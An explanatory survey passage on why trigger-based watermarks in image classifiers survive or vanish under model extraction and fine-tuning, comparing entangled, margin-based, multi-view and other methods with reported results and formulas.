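### How much of the mark survived

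Jia and colleagues tested the method with the same attack as on the digit classifier. The student trains on the owner's images, relabelled by the owner's model, and the copier also knows the network's design. The table compares entangled marks with marks planted by classification loss alone. It gives the percentage of triggers that received the target label, minus the false-match rate, with the reported spread.

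| Task | Ordinary mark: owner's model | Ordinary mark: student | Entangled mark: owner's model | Entangled mark: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.98 ± 0.03 | 0.31 ± 0.23 | 99.90 ± 0.11 | 65.68 ± 10.89 |
| Clothing images | 98.76 ± 1.07 | 8.96 ± 8.28 | 87.83 ± 5.86 | 58.10 ± 12.95 |
| Spoken words | 98.67 ± 0.94 | 3.55 ± 1.89 | 96.49 ± 2.18 | 41.65 ± 22.39 |
| Clothing images, residual network | 75.60 ± 15.09 | 5.68 ± 11.78 | 94.24 ± 5.50 | 24.63 ± 17.99 |
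| CIFAR-10 | 19.90 ± 15.48 | 7.83 ± 14.23 | 25.74 ± 8.67 | 18.74 ± 12.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.37 ± 13.44 | 8.31 ± 15.10 | 67.87 ± 10.97 | 21.55 ± 9.76 |

On handwritten digits, the difference is far larger than the spread. On CIFAR-10 the ranges overlap, so the averages are weaker evidence of an advantage. The CIFAR-10 figure is low mainly because the mark was hard to plant. The owner's model itself gave the chosen answer on only about a quarter of the triggers, and the student kept nearly three quarters of that. On CIFAR-100 and in the residual network for clothing images, the mark was much stronger in the owner's model, but the student lost about 70 per cent of it.

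### Why residual networks and many classes were harder

Each block in a residual network adds its input directly to its output, and this shortcut carries early differences between images forward to later layers. A 1 with a white square and an ordinary 9 share almost no visible features, so the shortcut can keep them distinguishable even if the layers inside the block would have merged them. If the owner raises $\kappa$ to force them together, the network may start to misclassify ordinary images of the source or target class.

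Jia and colleagues could still entangle triggers in deep convolutional networks without shortcuts, but not in comparable residual networks. For residual networks, they therefore took the source images from another dataset. For instance, they used handwritten digits to mark a clothing classifier. Training the model to assign these images to the target class harmed its performance on the task less, and enough of the mark survived to support an ownership claim.

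Performance also fell as the number of classes grew. Jia and colleagues suspect that a network with more classes has more clusters to keep apart, which makes it harder to bring two arbitrarily chosen clusters together. Even with ten classes, the choice of classes mattered. On clothing images, more of the mark tended to survive when the average source image resembled the average target image, but they found no clear trend for spoken words.

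### Triggers made from two ordinary classes

In *MEA-Defender*, Lv, Ma and colleagues (2024) get shared features another way, by building each trigger from pieces of the task's own data. For CIFAR-10, they paste part of an automobile picture over the right half of an airplane picture and label the result "bird". Blending the pixels or alternating stripes of the two pictures also worked. The copier's ordinary queries contain airplanes and automobiles, so the student has to learn the features of both, even if the copier never queries such a combination.

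Their training objective also controls the model's output on the triggers. Let $f$ be the owner's model, $x_w$ a trigger, and $x_a$ and $x_b$ ordinary images of the two source classes. The combination loss is

$$L_{\text{com}}=\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x_w),f(x_a)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x_w),f(x_b)\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and this term pulls the output for a trigger towards the outputs for airplanes and automobiles. A verification loss pulls the same output towards "bird". An output of 40 per cent bird, 30 per cent airplane and 30 per cent automobile, for example, would partly satisfy both. An evasion loss trains the model to answer "airplane" or "automobile" when the two are combined in any other way, so that only the secret recipe works as a trigger. Because these aims conflict, an algorithm recalculates the weight of each loss during training.

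Lv and colleagues reported that every marked model gave the chosen answer on all its triggers, and that students of the classifiers still gave it on 82.84 per cent on average, ranging from 59.20 per cent on a face-recognition task to 97.93 per cent on CIFAR-10. The face task had 1,283 people to tell apart, yet survival averaged 83.93 per cent over three extraction methods. The large number of classes that hampered entangled watermarking evidently did not prevent this method from working. When they varied the architectures of both networks on CIFAR-10, survival ranged from 54.95 to 76.20 per cent and was highest when the student had the same architecture as the owner's model.

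On CIFAR-10, with the verification loss but not the combination loss, the owner's model answered 80.80 per cent of triggers as intended and the student answered 26.95 per cent. With both losses, the owner's model answered 100 per cent as intended and the student 76.20 per cent. Part of the student's gain may come from the stronger mark in the owner's model, but the student also kept a much larger proportion of the mark.

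Lv and colleagues attribute the result to where the owner's model places the triggers. The mixed images lie between the airplane and automobile clusters in an unmarked model but merge with the bird cluster in the marked one, so a student that learns to label birds correctly should also label the triggers "bird".

That explanation leaves out a step. The unmarked model also learned to recognise birds from ordinary pictures, but it placed the mixed images elsewhere. A student does not inherit the owner's arrangement of images, so if it places the triggers among the birds, something in the owner's answers must have led it to.

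### Do shared features cause the survival?

Jia and colleagues found that increasing $\kappa$ raised both the mark's survival rate and its entanglement, measured as the similarity between the network's representations of triggers and ordinary data. But a higher $\kappa$ changes the whole training process, including the model's answers to ordinary queries, so the similarity could be a side effect of whatever made the mark survive.

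Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Class-feature Watermark*, turned entanglement into a single number that allows comparison between methods. They average the representations of the triggers at each layer, average those of the ordinary data, and take the cosine similarity of the two averages. This is 1 if the averages point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The final score is the lowest value at any layer:

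$$E=\min_l\frac{\lvert\bar h_l(T)\cdot\bar h_l(D)\rvert}{\lVert\bar h_l(T)\rVert\,\lVert\bar h_l(D)\rVert}$$

Here $\bar h_l(T)$ and $\bar h_l(D)$ are the average representations of the triggers and the ordinary data at layer $l$. The formula takes the minimum over layers because the authors think one layer with perpendicular representations is enough to stop the transfer. They prove a related result for linear models.

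Across seven kinds of watermark and backdoor, marks with higher scores survived extraction better, and for several kinds survival dropped sharply when the score was below 0.3. Even a simple sticker survived well when its score was high enough. But Xiao and colleagues varied the score by comparing different methods and by changing the share of triggers in the training data, and either change could affect survival in ways other than through the score.

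Their test on a single trigger design is more informative. They took 150 images from ten CIFAR-100 classes that do not occur in CIFAR-10, gave them all the same label, and trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on them with different additional losses. Every owner's model assigned that label to at least 99 per cent of the triggers.

| Additional loss | Entanglement score | Survival in the student (%) |
|---|---|---|
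| None | 0.19 | 57.33 |
| Soft nearest neighbour loss | 0.85 | 73.33 |
| Direct increase of cosine similarity | 0.92 | 92.00 |
| Keeping triggers close together | 0.04 | 68.67 |
| Cosine similarity and closeness together | 0.75 | 91.33 |

Directly raising the triggers' similarity to ordinary data increased survival by 35 percentage points, which supports the view that entanglement helps a mark survive. But the similarity score does not reliably predict survival. The mark with the lowest score survived better than the one trained with no additional loss, and a mark scoring 0.75 survived far better than one scoring 0.85. The lowest-scoring mark was trained with a loss that keeps the triggers close to one another along the directions in which extraction most distorts the representations. Closeness among the triggers can evidently improve survival without increasing their measured similarity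 to ordinary data.

More than half of the triggers survived with no additional loss. Coverage may account for some of this, because the copier's query set also included ImageNet pictures from outside the task, though none from the trigger classes. A model that has learned to put 150 assorted outside pictures in one class may put other outside pictures there too, and the student would learn from those answers.

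The cosine between averages is also an imprecise measure. Two groups can have similar averages even if no individual trigger resembles an individual ordinary image. In many networks, neuron outputs are never negative, so any two groups are likely to have some positive similarity. The score is also measured on the owner's model, but the mark has to survive in the student.

Jia and colleagues tested student models by deleting the neurons that ordinary inputs activated least often, which should remove a mark stored apart from the task. In students of entangled models, the mark's survival rate fell below 20 per cent only after accuracy on the task had dropped by more than 40 percentage points. The surviving mark therefore depended on neurons that the task used.

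They also trained students to keep the triggers apart from the target class. This attack assumes that the copier knows everything about the mark except which two classes it links. When the copier guessed the classes correctly, survival fell from 48.81 to 6.34 per cent on clothing images and from 41.62 to 0.08 per cent on handwritten digits. This suggests that the overlap in the student matters, although the attack also exposes the student to the triggers. A wrong guess also reduced survival, to 22.82 per cent on clothing images and 30.14 per cent on digits.

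Another of their experiments shows that sharing neurons is not enough to protect a mark. A copier added a second, entangled watermark to a student that already carried the owner's. Jia and colleagues then pruned the student and retrained it on ordinary data labelled by the owner's model. The copier's mark disappeared after they removed less than a tenth of the neurons, while the owner's remained. The same method had produced both marks, but the model that labelled the retraining data carried only the owner's. Jia and colleagues conclude that labels on ordinary data carry information about the owner's watermark.

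Whether the mark survives also depends on the form of the model's answers. Yang and colleagues extracted CIFAR-10 models that carried the two-class mark designed by Lv and colleagues. In one attack, 92.15 per cent of the triggers survived with soft labels and 36.17 per cent with hard labels. The features inside the owner's model cannot explain that difference, because they do not depend on how its interface reports an answer. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that their mark does not survive extraction with hard labels, and they attribute this to such labels giving less information about the boundaries between classes.

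The coverage argument implies that entangling can work only by changing the answers to the copier's queries, or by using triggers that a student handles as intended once it has learned the task. Shared features may be a good way to change those answers, but they do not guarantee that the answers will change.

A loss that forces features together is also not always necessary. Yang and colleagues made each trigger from four ordinary images, each shrunk to a quarter of the frame, taken from classes chosen to represent the whole task. On CIFAR-10, 82.30 per cent of the triggers survived when the owner used only classification losses. Adding a loss that drew examples with the same label together raised this to 94.61 per cent, so most of the survival came from the choice of triggers. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (2025) reports that even pictures unrelated to the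 task survived in a residual network, at 69 per cent with entangled watermarking and 18 to 42 per cent with four other methods. *T2S* improves survival with feedback from a simulated student and no entangling loss, though shared features might still develop as a by-product.

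## Third explanation: triggers are isolated exceptions that a student smooths over

The coverage and separate-storage arguments work best for triggers that look nothing like the model's normal inputs. But an owner can also make a trigger from an ordinary photograph, for example by changing its label from "cat" to "truck". Students usually lose these triggers too, even though the copier's queries probably include many cats and the model can recognise the relabelled cat by the same features as the others.

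A third explanation is that the trigger is an isolated exception. The owner's model labels the trigger photograph, and perhaps tiny variations on it, "truck", but it labels everything similar "cat". The student learns from the similar pictures to label the whole region "cat", including the trigger.

Suppose a model takes a number between 0 and 1 and should answer A below 0.5 and B above it. The owner plants a trigger at 0.8 with the answer A, and the trained model answers A in an interval 0.001 wide around 0.8. If a copier sends 500 random queries, the chance that all of them miss the interval is 61 per cent. In that case the copier sees only Bs on both sides of the interval, and the student answers B at 0.8. If the interval is 0.01 wide, about five queries fall in it on average, and the chance that all of them miss it is below 1 per cent.

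Unlike in the coverage argument, the queries here determine the student's answer on a trigger, and that answer is not the one the owner chose. A mislabelled trigger may therefore be less likely to survive if it resembles ordinary data. The extraction results in *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* fit this prediction. With every embedding method, the residual network from the previous section kept at least 18 per cent of the triggers that were unrelated pictures, but it kept only 1.5 to 8.5 per cent of those that were task images with content stamped on them. Vision transformers, a different type of network, showed the same ordering.

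### A hundred relabelled photographs

*Margin-based Neural Network Watermarking* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated the loss of a watermark whose triggers were ordinary task images. The triggers were 100 CIFAR-10 photographs that the model would not otherwise train on, each given a random wrong label. After ordinary joint training, the owner's model was 93.10 per cent accurate on the task and gave every trigger its assigned label. A student trained on that model's answers was 90.60 per cent accurate but gave none of the triggers their assigned labels, classifying them correctly instead.

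Kim and colleagues attribute the loss of the watermark to triggers being few and having labels that contradict the rest of the data. In a small artificial dataset with two classes, they found that ordinary training left the mislabelled trigger close to the decision boundary, the line where the model's answer changes. The trigger was also far from the other examples in the network's internal representation. The student's boundary was slightly different, which put the trigger back in its original class.

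The zero match rate on CIFAR-10 does not by itself favour this explanation over coverage. Every trigger's chosen label is wrong, so a competent model trained independently would also match almost none of them. Stronger evidence requires varying how isolated the triggers are and checking whether their survival changes.

### Widening the exception

Kim and colleagues' remedy is to enlarge the region in which the owner's model gives the chosen answer. The distance from an input to the nearest point where the answer changes is its margin, and their method trains the model to give every trigger a large one. With $D$ for the task data, $T$ for the triggers and $f_t(x)$ for the probability of the chosen label $t$, the objective is

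$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}-\log f_y(x)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{|T|}\sum_{(x,t)\in T}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}-\log f_t(x+\delta)$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\delta$ is a change to the trigger image, and $\epsilon$ limits how much any one colour value may change. The inner maximum finds the permitted change that pushes the model furthest from the chosen answer. The outer minimum adjusts the weights so that the model still gives the chosen answer after that change. $\lambda$ sets how much weight the triggers get relative to the task.

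A training step uses a batch of ordinary images and a batch of 25 triggers. For each trigger, the computer works out whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss, then moves the value one level in that direction on the 0 to 255 scale. It does this five times. It then adds the loss on the altered triggers to the loss on the ordinary images and updates the weights. The owner discards the altered triggers and verifies the watermark with the original photographs.

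The table compares the results with those of randomised smoothing, an earlier method that trains a mark to withstand small random changes to the model's weights. The students learned from soft labels for the owner's training images. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Method | Owner's accuracy | Triggers, owner's model | Triggers, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Randomised smoothing | 84.17 | 95.67 | 7.67 |
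| CIFAR-10 | Margin-based | 87.81 | 100.00 | 82.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | Randomised smoothing | 59.87 | 99.00 | 2.67 |
| CIFAR-100 | Margin-based | 62.13 | 100.00 | 70.67 |

Protection against small weight changes helps little against a student, because the student starts from entirely different weights. A wide margin in the space of images evidently helps much more. On CIFAR-10, it also kept 51 per cent of the triggers in students trained on hard labels, and 73 per cent when the copier added true labels. The owner's model was about five percentage points less accurate than the 93.10 per cent that ordinary joint training achieved. The student, at 91.17 per cent, was more accurate than the owner's model. It had evidently lost many of that model's errors on ordinary images while keeping most of the planted ones.

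Kim and colleagues estimated that the triggers' margin was at most 0.0232 in the owner's model and 0.0094 in the soft-label student, about 40 per cent as large, with colour values running from 0 to 1. They also increased the number of search steps from one to eight and enlarged the permitted change to match. Larger margins raised the survival rate but lowered the accuracy of the owner's model. Some triggers were still lost at the largest setting because training could not give all of them a large enough margin.

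In another experiment, the copier trained the student on queries altered slightly in the direction that most changed the owner's answer. Such queries trace the owner's decision boundary more closely than ordinary photographs do. The student then gave the chosen answer on 98.33 per cent of the triggers. This strongly supports the view that students lose triggers because they copy the boundary only coarsely, although the altered queries may also have been closer to the triggers themselves.

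### How the wider exception reaches the student

In the one-dimensional example, a wider gap works because more queries fall inside it. With photographs, hardly any query will fall inside the region that the training objective protects, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values and two different photographs will almost always differ by more than five levels in at least one of them. The margin must therefore also change the model's answers outside that region.

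Zhu, Liang and colleagues, in *Reliable Model Watermarking*, tested whether such changes carry the mark. Their margin-marked CIFAR-10 model classified only 88.46 per cent of its training images correctly, whereas an ordinary network of the same design gets nearly all of them right. When the copier used those images as queries, 78.6 per cent of the triggers survived. They then removed every query that the owner's model had misclassified and trained a new student, in which 53.4 per cent survived. The same filter reduced survival from 87.8 to 30.4 per cent for the mark made from two ordinary classes, described in the previous section.

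A large part of both marks therefore seems to have reached the student through the marked models' mistakes on ordinary images. Filtering also removed more than a tenth of the margin-marked model's queries, including many of the hardest, so part of that model's drop may have another cause. The triggers that still survived probably reached the student through the lower probabilities in the soft labels, since every remaining query had the correct top class.

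Zhu and colleagues tested an extreme version of the idea with a deliberately crude watermark. They relabelled some unaltered images of one CIFAR-100 class as another class and trained the model on them after every ordinary batch. The model learned to assign the whole source class to the target class, and nearly all the triggers survived. Overall accuracy fell by only about one percentage point, because the source class was one of a hundred. Training on the triggers less often restored accuracy on the source class but quickly weakened the watermark in the student.

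Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared scattered exceptions with grouped ones in the 2026 version of *Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory*. They rotated 250 CIFAR-10 images from a single class and gave them either random labels or one shared wrong label. With random labels, the owner's model gave the chosen answer on 92.27 per cent of the triggers, a distilled student on 13.07 per cent, and an unmarked model on 9.20 per cent. With the shared label, a distilled student gave the chosen answer on 46.53 per cent.

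That comparison supports the isolated-exception argument, because the images were of the same kind and only the labels differed. But the shared label also reduced the accuracy of the owner's model by 11.31 percentage points, roughly what a ten-class model would lose by getting one whole class wrong. The triggers with the shared label survived better, but they were no longer a small exception to what the model had learned.

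### Later tests of the margin method

Other researchers have repeated the margin-based method on CIFAR-10 with very different results. Li, Maharana and Guo (2024), in *Not Just Change the Labels, Learn the Features*, gave the owner half of the training images and the copier the other half. Xiao and colleagues allowed 25,000 queries in each of two extraction attacks.

| Test | Copier's queries | Owner's accuracy (%) | Triggers surviving (%) |
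|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Owner's training images | 87.81 | 82.00 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Owner's training images | 85.73 | 78.60 |
| Li and colleagues | Separate CIFAR-10 images | 83.80 | 46 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 25,000 queries | 73.77 | 10 |

In Xiao and colleagues' test, an unmarked model also matched 10 per cent, so none of the mark remained. They attribute the owner's poor accuracy to a conflict between the method and data augmentation, the common practice of training on randomly altered copies of each image. Li and colleagues argue that the method needs the copier to use the owner's training data. This would make sense if the mark is passed on through errors on those particular images, but it doesn't explain every result. When Kim and colleagues' copier used photographs of house numbers as queries, 72 per cent of the triggers survived, and Zhu and colleagues found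 that 76 per cent survived with CIFAR-100 images.

Trigger survival also depends on the student's design. When Kim and colleagues replaced the student's residual network with VGG11, an older design without shortcuts, survival fell to 32 per cent, although the student was 86 per cent accurate on the task. Different networks interpolate differently between the same queries, so an exception wide enough for one student to learn may be too narrow for another.

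### Triggers that already lean towards the chosen label

An owner can keep the exception small but place it where the surrounding data conflict less with its label. Li and colleagues do this with multi-view images, which have features of more than one class, such as a horse with the colouring of a dog. If the owner labels this image "dog", the model can learn to rely on the colouring. The copier's queries include real dogs with similar colouring, which the owner's model labels "dog", so the student learns the same association. The student may then classify the horse as a dog without having seen it.

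In the simplified model, each class has one feature direction, and these directions are perpendicular. A classifier whose weights point along them gives an image made of 0.2 parts horse and 0.8 parts dog a score of 0.2 for "horse" and 0.8 for "dog". A student that has learned the two directions from ordinary images of horses and dogs will give the owner's chosen answer for this image.

To find such images, Li and colleagues first train an unmarked model. Let $z_j(x)$ be its raw score for class $j$, and let $y$ be the true class of image $x$. They calculate

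$$m(x)=\max_{j\neq y} z_j(x)-z_y(x)$$

A clear image of a horse might score 9 for "horse" and 1 for the closest rival class, which gives $m=-8$. An ambiguous one might score 5 and 4.7, which gives $m=-0.3$. The trigger set consists of the 100 images with the highest $m$, each relabeled with its rival class.

They then train the marked model on the task data and the triggers, with an additional penalty:

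$$\frac{\alpha}{|T|}\sum_{(x,t)\in T}\lVert h(x)-\bar h_t\rVert_2$$

$h(x)$ is the network's internal representation of the trigger, $\bar h_t$ is the average representation of the chosen class during the previous pass through the data, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pulls each trigger's representation towards that average, which should teach the model to classify the trigger by features that the class really has.

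With the penalty, 74 per cent of the triggers on CIFAR-10 survived with soft labels and 56 per cent with hard labels. Without it, 52 per cent survived with soft labels, but the owner's model was more accurate, at 91.70 per cent instead of 87.90. With the penalty and soft labels, 77 per cent survived on CIFAR-100 and 82 per cent on ImageNet.

Their comparisons of different images and labels are a more direct test of the isolated-exception argument. The table gives survival with soft labels.

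| Images chosen | Label given | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most ambiguous | Closest rival | 74 | 77 |
| Random | Closest rival | 12 | 56 |
| Most clear-cut | Closest rival | 1 | 9 |
| Most ambiguous | Random wrong class | 32 | 15 |
| Most ambiguous | Least likely class | 2 | 9 |

Hardly any triggers survived if they were deep inside their true class or were ambiguous images with an implausible label. Every trigger in the table was a task image, so resemblance to the copier's queries cannot explain the differences. But the supply of suitable images is limited. When Li and colleagues doubled the trigger set to 200, the number of surviving triggers rose only from 75 to 88.

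Part of the survival comes from the trigger images themselves and would occur without any copying. Li and colleagues compare each student with an independently trained model. The margin-based method had a survival rate of 46 per cent, with a p-value of about $10^{-14}$. Multi-view triggers without the penalty had a higher survival rate, 52 per cent, but weaker evidence of copying, with a p-value of $10^{-4}$. The independent model must therefore have given the chosen label to a fair number of the multi-view triggers too.

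### Triggers on which altered copies agree

Pautov and colleagues search a finished model for unusual answers that are likely to persist in a copy, instead of planting triggers in it. They blend two held-out images from different classes in random proportions. If the owner's model assigns the blend to a third class, the blend becomes a candidate trigger with that class as its label. For example, a blend of a ship and a frog would qualify if the model classified it as a bird. Because the model isn't trained further, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 stays at 91.0 per cent.

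Pautov and colleagues next discard fragile candidates. They add random noise to the owner's weights to make 64 proxy models, which stand in for stolen copies. The straight-line distance between the owner's weights and each proxy's may not exceed 40. They keep a candidate only if all 64 proxies give the same answer as the owner's model. A candidate near a decision boundary will usually fail, since a small change in the weights can move the boundary past it.

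They support the method with a probability argument. For a candidate $x$, let $p(x)$ be the chance that a randomly drawn proxy agrees with the owner's model. Each proxy is like a toss of a biased coin, and $m$ agreements in a row suggest that $p(x)$ is high. A standard confidence bound, the Clopper–Pearson interval, gives

$$p(x)\;\ge\;\left(\frac{\alpha}{2}\right)^{1/m}$$

with confidence of at least $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is now the permitted chance of error. For $m=64$ and $\alpha=0.05$, the bound is about 0.94. Pautov and colleagues then prove that, with probability at least $(1-\alpha)^n$, a random proxy is expected to match at least this share of a set of $n$ triggers.

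With the paper's settings, the guarantee holds with a probability of only about 0.6 per cent ($0.95^{100}$). An owner could fix this by using a stricter $\alpha$ of 0.0005, which raises the probability to about 95 per cent and lowers the bound only to 0.88. Selection is harder to fix, because the confidence bound applies to a candidate chosen in advance, whereas the method screens many candidates and keeps those that pass. Of 10,000 candidates with a true agreement rate of 0.9, about 12 would pass all 64 checks by luck.

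The largest assumption is that stolen models resemble the proxies. Pautov and colleagues measured the distance between the owner's weights and those of real students, which averaged 45 to 55 on CIFAR-10 and about 82 on CIFAR-100. These averages exceed the guarantee's limit of 40, so it does not cover the students. Distance between weights is also a poor guide to behaviour, because renumbering a network's hidden units reorders its weights without changing any of its answers.

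Most triggers nevertheless survived. Soft-label students matched 85.1 per cent of the triggers on CIFAR-10 and 78.8 per cent on CIFAR-100, and a VGG11 student matched 80.1 per cent on CIFAR-10. These results show that stable answers transfer, but copying explains only part of the agreement, since independent CIFAR-10 models matched 53 to 58 per cent of the triggers.

### Difficult images with correct labels

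Zhu and colleagues remove the contradiction by giving the triggers correct labels. They generate the images with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. They adjust the starting noise, the intermediate steps and the finished picture so that ordinary classifiers misclassify the picture while it still clearly shows the intended class. The owner then trains the model to classify these pictures correctly, as Frontier Stitching does with adversarial examples.

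Correct labels do not guarantee transfer, so Zhu and colleagues also train the owner's model to be easier to imitate. They train it to give similar answers when a patch of the image is missing, soften its output probabilities as in classic distillation, and favour weights that can change slightly without disturbing the watermark.

The score subtracts the suspect's accuracy on a control set of generated pictures that the marked model gets wrong, to exclude matches that any good model would produce. Unmarked models scored between −1 and 0.2 per cent. Students scored 88.0 per cent on CIFAR-10, 83.0 per cent on CIFAR-100 and 68.0 per cent on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The owner's CIFAR-10 model was 94.04 per cent accurate on the task.

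This result is consistent with the isolated-exception argument, since triggers that ordinary data do not contradict survived well. But Zhu and colleagues changed the training of the whole model as well as the triggers, so the choice of triggers may not be the only reason the mark survived. Their model classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly, so in this case the mark cannot have reached the student through wrong answers to the copier's queries.

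## Does fine-tuning erase the mark or only hide it?

Unlike a student, a fine-tuned copy starts with the mark in its weights. Whether it keeps the mark depends on how far, and in which direction, further training moves those weights. The networks that Poursiami and colleagues fine-tuned still matched nearly all of their 50 triggers, but other experiments found heavy losses. In *Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2023) marked a CIFAR-10 classifier using photographs of house numbers as triggers, and only 19 per cent of the triggers still worked after fine-tuning.

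A low match count does not prove that the mark is gone. Fine-tuning may have overwritten whatever produced the trigger answers, or it may have left most of that mechanism in place and shifted the network just enough to stop it working. In the second case, the owner may be able to revive the mark.

### Forgetting and loss basins

Networks often lose an old task when they train on a new one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In this explanation of watermark loss, the triggers are the old task and the copier's data is the new one. Nothing in the new data reinforces the trigger answers, so each training step can damage them, and the damage accumulates.

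*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves a version of this for strongly convex losses. Such a loss has a single lowest point, which training reaches from any starting point. Enough fine-tuning on clean data therefore removes the trigger, and a well-chosen learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, speeds this up.

The trigger survived in the earlier linear example because the loss is flat along the third weight, and therefore not strongly convex. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would remove the flat direction and slowly pull the third weight from 4 towards 0. In plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.05 and a decay of 0.0005, the weight would still be about 3.1 after 10,000 steps.

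The loss of a neural network has many low regions. One can picture it as a landscape in which every setting of the weights is a location and the loss is the height. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) treats models as sharing a basin if straight lines lead from them to the same low points without the loss rising on the way. To compare two models with weights $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$, researchers usually measure the loss at points between them:

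$$\theta_t=(1-t)\,\theta_0+t\,\theta_1,\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

A sharp rise along this line is called a barrier. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) found no barrier between models fine-tuned separately from the same starting weights. On the basin account, a fine-tuned copy stays in the low region where the owner's training ended. It may have moved to a part where the triggers fail, but it is still close to weights that worked for both the task and the triggers.

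Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, give a reason to expect that fine-tuning preserves learned behavior. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with a small square whose position indicated the class, and the networks relied on it. They argue that two models with a loss barrier between them must use different cues. Ordinary fine-tuning usually produces no barrier between the original and fine-tuned networks, so a network may still use the square after training on images without it. The argument makes this likely rather than certain, because two models without a barrier between them could still use different cues.

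### How far the mark extends around the owner's weights

Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, fine-tuned networks with planted backdoors on clean images. They then measured the loss along the line from the original weights ($t=0$) through the fine-tuned ones ($t=1$) to $t=2$. Three of the four backdoors still worked at $t=1$. Slightly past that point, triggers began to fail while performance on clean images hardly changed.

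Their explanation is a standard approximation. Let $L_T$ be the loss on the triggers, $d$ the change in the weights from fine-tuning, and $H$ the matrix that describes how $L_T$ curves around the original weights $\theta_0$. Then

$$L_T(\theta_0+t\,d)-L_T(\theta_0)\;\approx\;\frac{t^2}{2}\,d^{\top}H\,d$$

The formula has no linear term in $t$ because Wei and colleagues assume that the original training ended at a minimum of the trigger loss. Moving twice as far in the same direction therefore raises the trigger loss four times as much. The loss barely rises in directions where its curvature is close to zero.

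Gan and colleagues measured how the direction of a weight change affects the mark, expressing each change as a fraction of the length of the whole weight vector. Fine-tuning moved one marked network by 0.14 and left it with a low survival rate. A change of only 0.03, in the direction most harmful to the triggers, brought the rate close to zero. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed high in both cases, so a copier can reach many accurate models that lack the mark.

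Both accounts are consistent with a trigger loss that rises with distance, but they differ on what further training on ordinary data should do to the copy. If the mark is being forgotten, more training without triggers should weaken it further. If the copy is still in the old basin, training on the owner's original data might move it back toward the original model.

### Reviving the mark without showing the triggers

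Ngo, Heng and colleagues tested this in *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*. They compared five ways of embedding a mark in CIFAR-10 classifiers:

- ordinary joint training, as Adi and colleagues did it
- ROWBACK, which varies the layers it trains so that the mark spreads through the network
- entangled watermarking
- training against harmful weight changes, the method of Gan and colleagues
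- randomised smoothing

Each trigger set had 200 images, which were photographs with added noise, photographs with stamped text, adversarial examples or unrelated house numbers. In some runs every trigger had the label "airplane", and in others the triggers had several labels. The networks were an 18-layer residual network and a small vision transformer, although ROWBACK and entangled watermarking ran only on the residual network.

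Ngo and colleagues used 70 per cent of the remaining training images to train the owner's models and kept the other 30 per cent for the copier. The copier fine-tuned these models for 50 passes at a learning rate of 0.0001, 0.0005 or 0.001. Trigger accuracy fell under all five embedding methods, usually furthest under ROWBACK, and no method was consistently the best. The researchers then retrained the copies for 30 passes on the owner's original images, without triggers.

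| Trigger | Result of retraining on the owner's clean images |
|---|---|
| Added noise | Recovered to as much as 100 per cent after the lowest fine-tuning rate, with no clear trend after the higher ones |
| House numbers | Rose after every fine-tuning rate in the residual network, but swung between low and high values after the two higher ones |
| Adversarial examples | Recovered after the lowest rate and sometimes after the middle one |
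| Stamped text | Recovered little, and sometimes fell further |

Forgetting alone does not predict these recoveries. Ngo and colleagues suggest that house numbers did best because they share few features with the task's images, so fine-tuning hardly disturbs the network's ability to recognise them. Stamped photographs share most of their content with ordinary ones, and both rounds of training interfere with them.

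Ngo and colleagues state that retraining improves trigger accuracy only in a model that once carried the mark, but they report no control in which an unmarked network went through the same steps. The missing control matters most for the runs in which all triggers share one label. Noisy photographs have much in common, so even a network that was never marked might classify most of them as "airplane" after one pass and "bird" after the next. Its match rate would then swing widely even though it had never learned the triggers. On the residual network, however, triggers with several labels behaved much like those with one, so such swings probably do not explain all of the recovery.

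*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) compared unmarked networks with networks that existing methods had apparently cleaned of a backdoor. Both kinds were trained for five passes on 1,000 images, a few of which contained the trigger. The backdoor returned quickly in the cleaned networks, with an average recovery of about 82 and 85 per cent after two of the best cleaning methods. The unmarked networks did not learn it, so the cleaned ones must have retained something. One cleaning method, training on the real triggers with correct labels, did erase the backdoor. In a network cleaned this way, the trigger's success rate was only 2.22 per cent after the attempt to revive it.

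Their results support the view that the mark is only hidden, but they complicate the basin account. They found a barrier in the error on triggered images along the straight line from the backdoored network to each cleaned one, and concluded that the two were in separate basins. A trace of the mark can evidently remain after the network leaves the basin. However, the cleaning methods were designed to remove backdoors, and ordinary fine-tuning may not move a network as far.

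### Why the same treatment failed on students

Ngo and colleagues also extracted students, using the owner's training images and hard labels. Retraining these students for 30 passes on the same images with their true labels did not improve their trigger accuracy. They attribute this to the student's different position in weight space, since it started from random weights and has no earlier marked state nearby to return to. The same result also follows from the coverage argument, for the simpler reason that the student never learned most of the triggers.

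The two treatments were not quite equivalent. The fine-tuned copies had just trained for 50 passes on the copier's images, so returning to the owner's images changed their training data. The students had just trained on the owner's images with nearly the same labels, so the second round gave them little new information. A closer comparison would first fine-tune the students on the copier's images.

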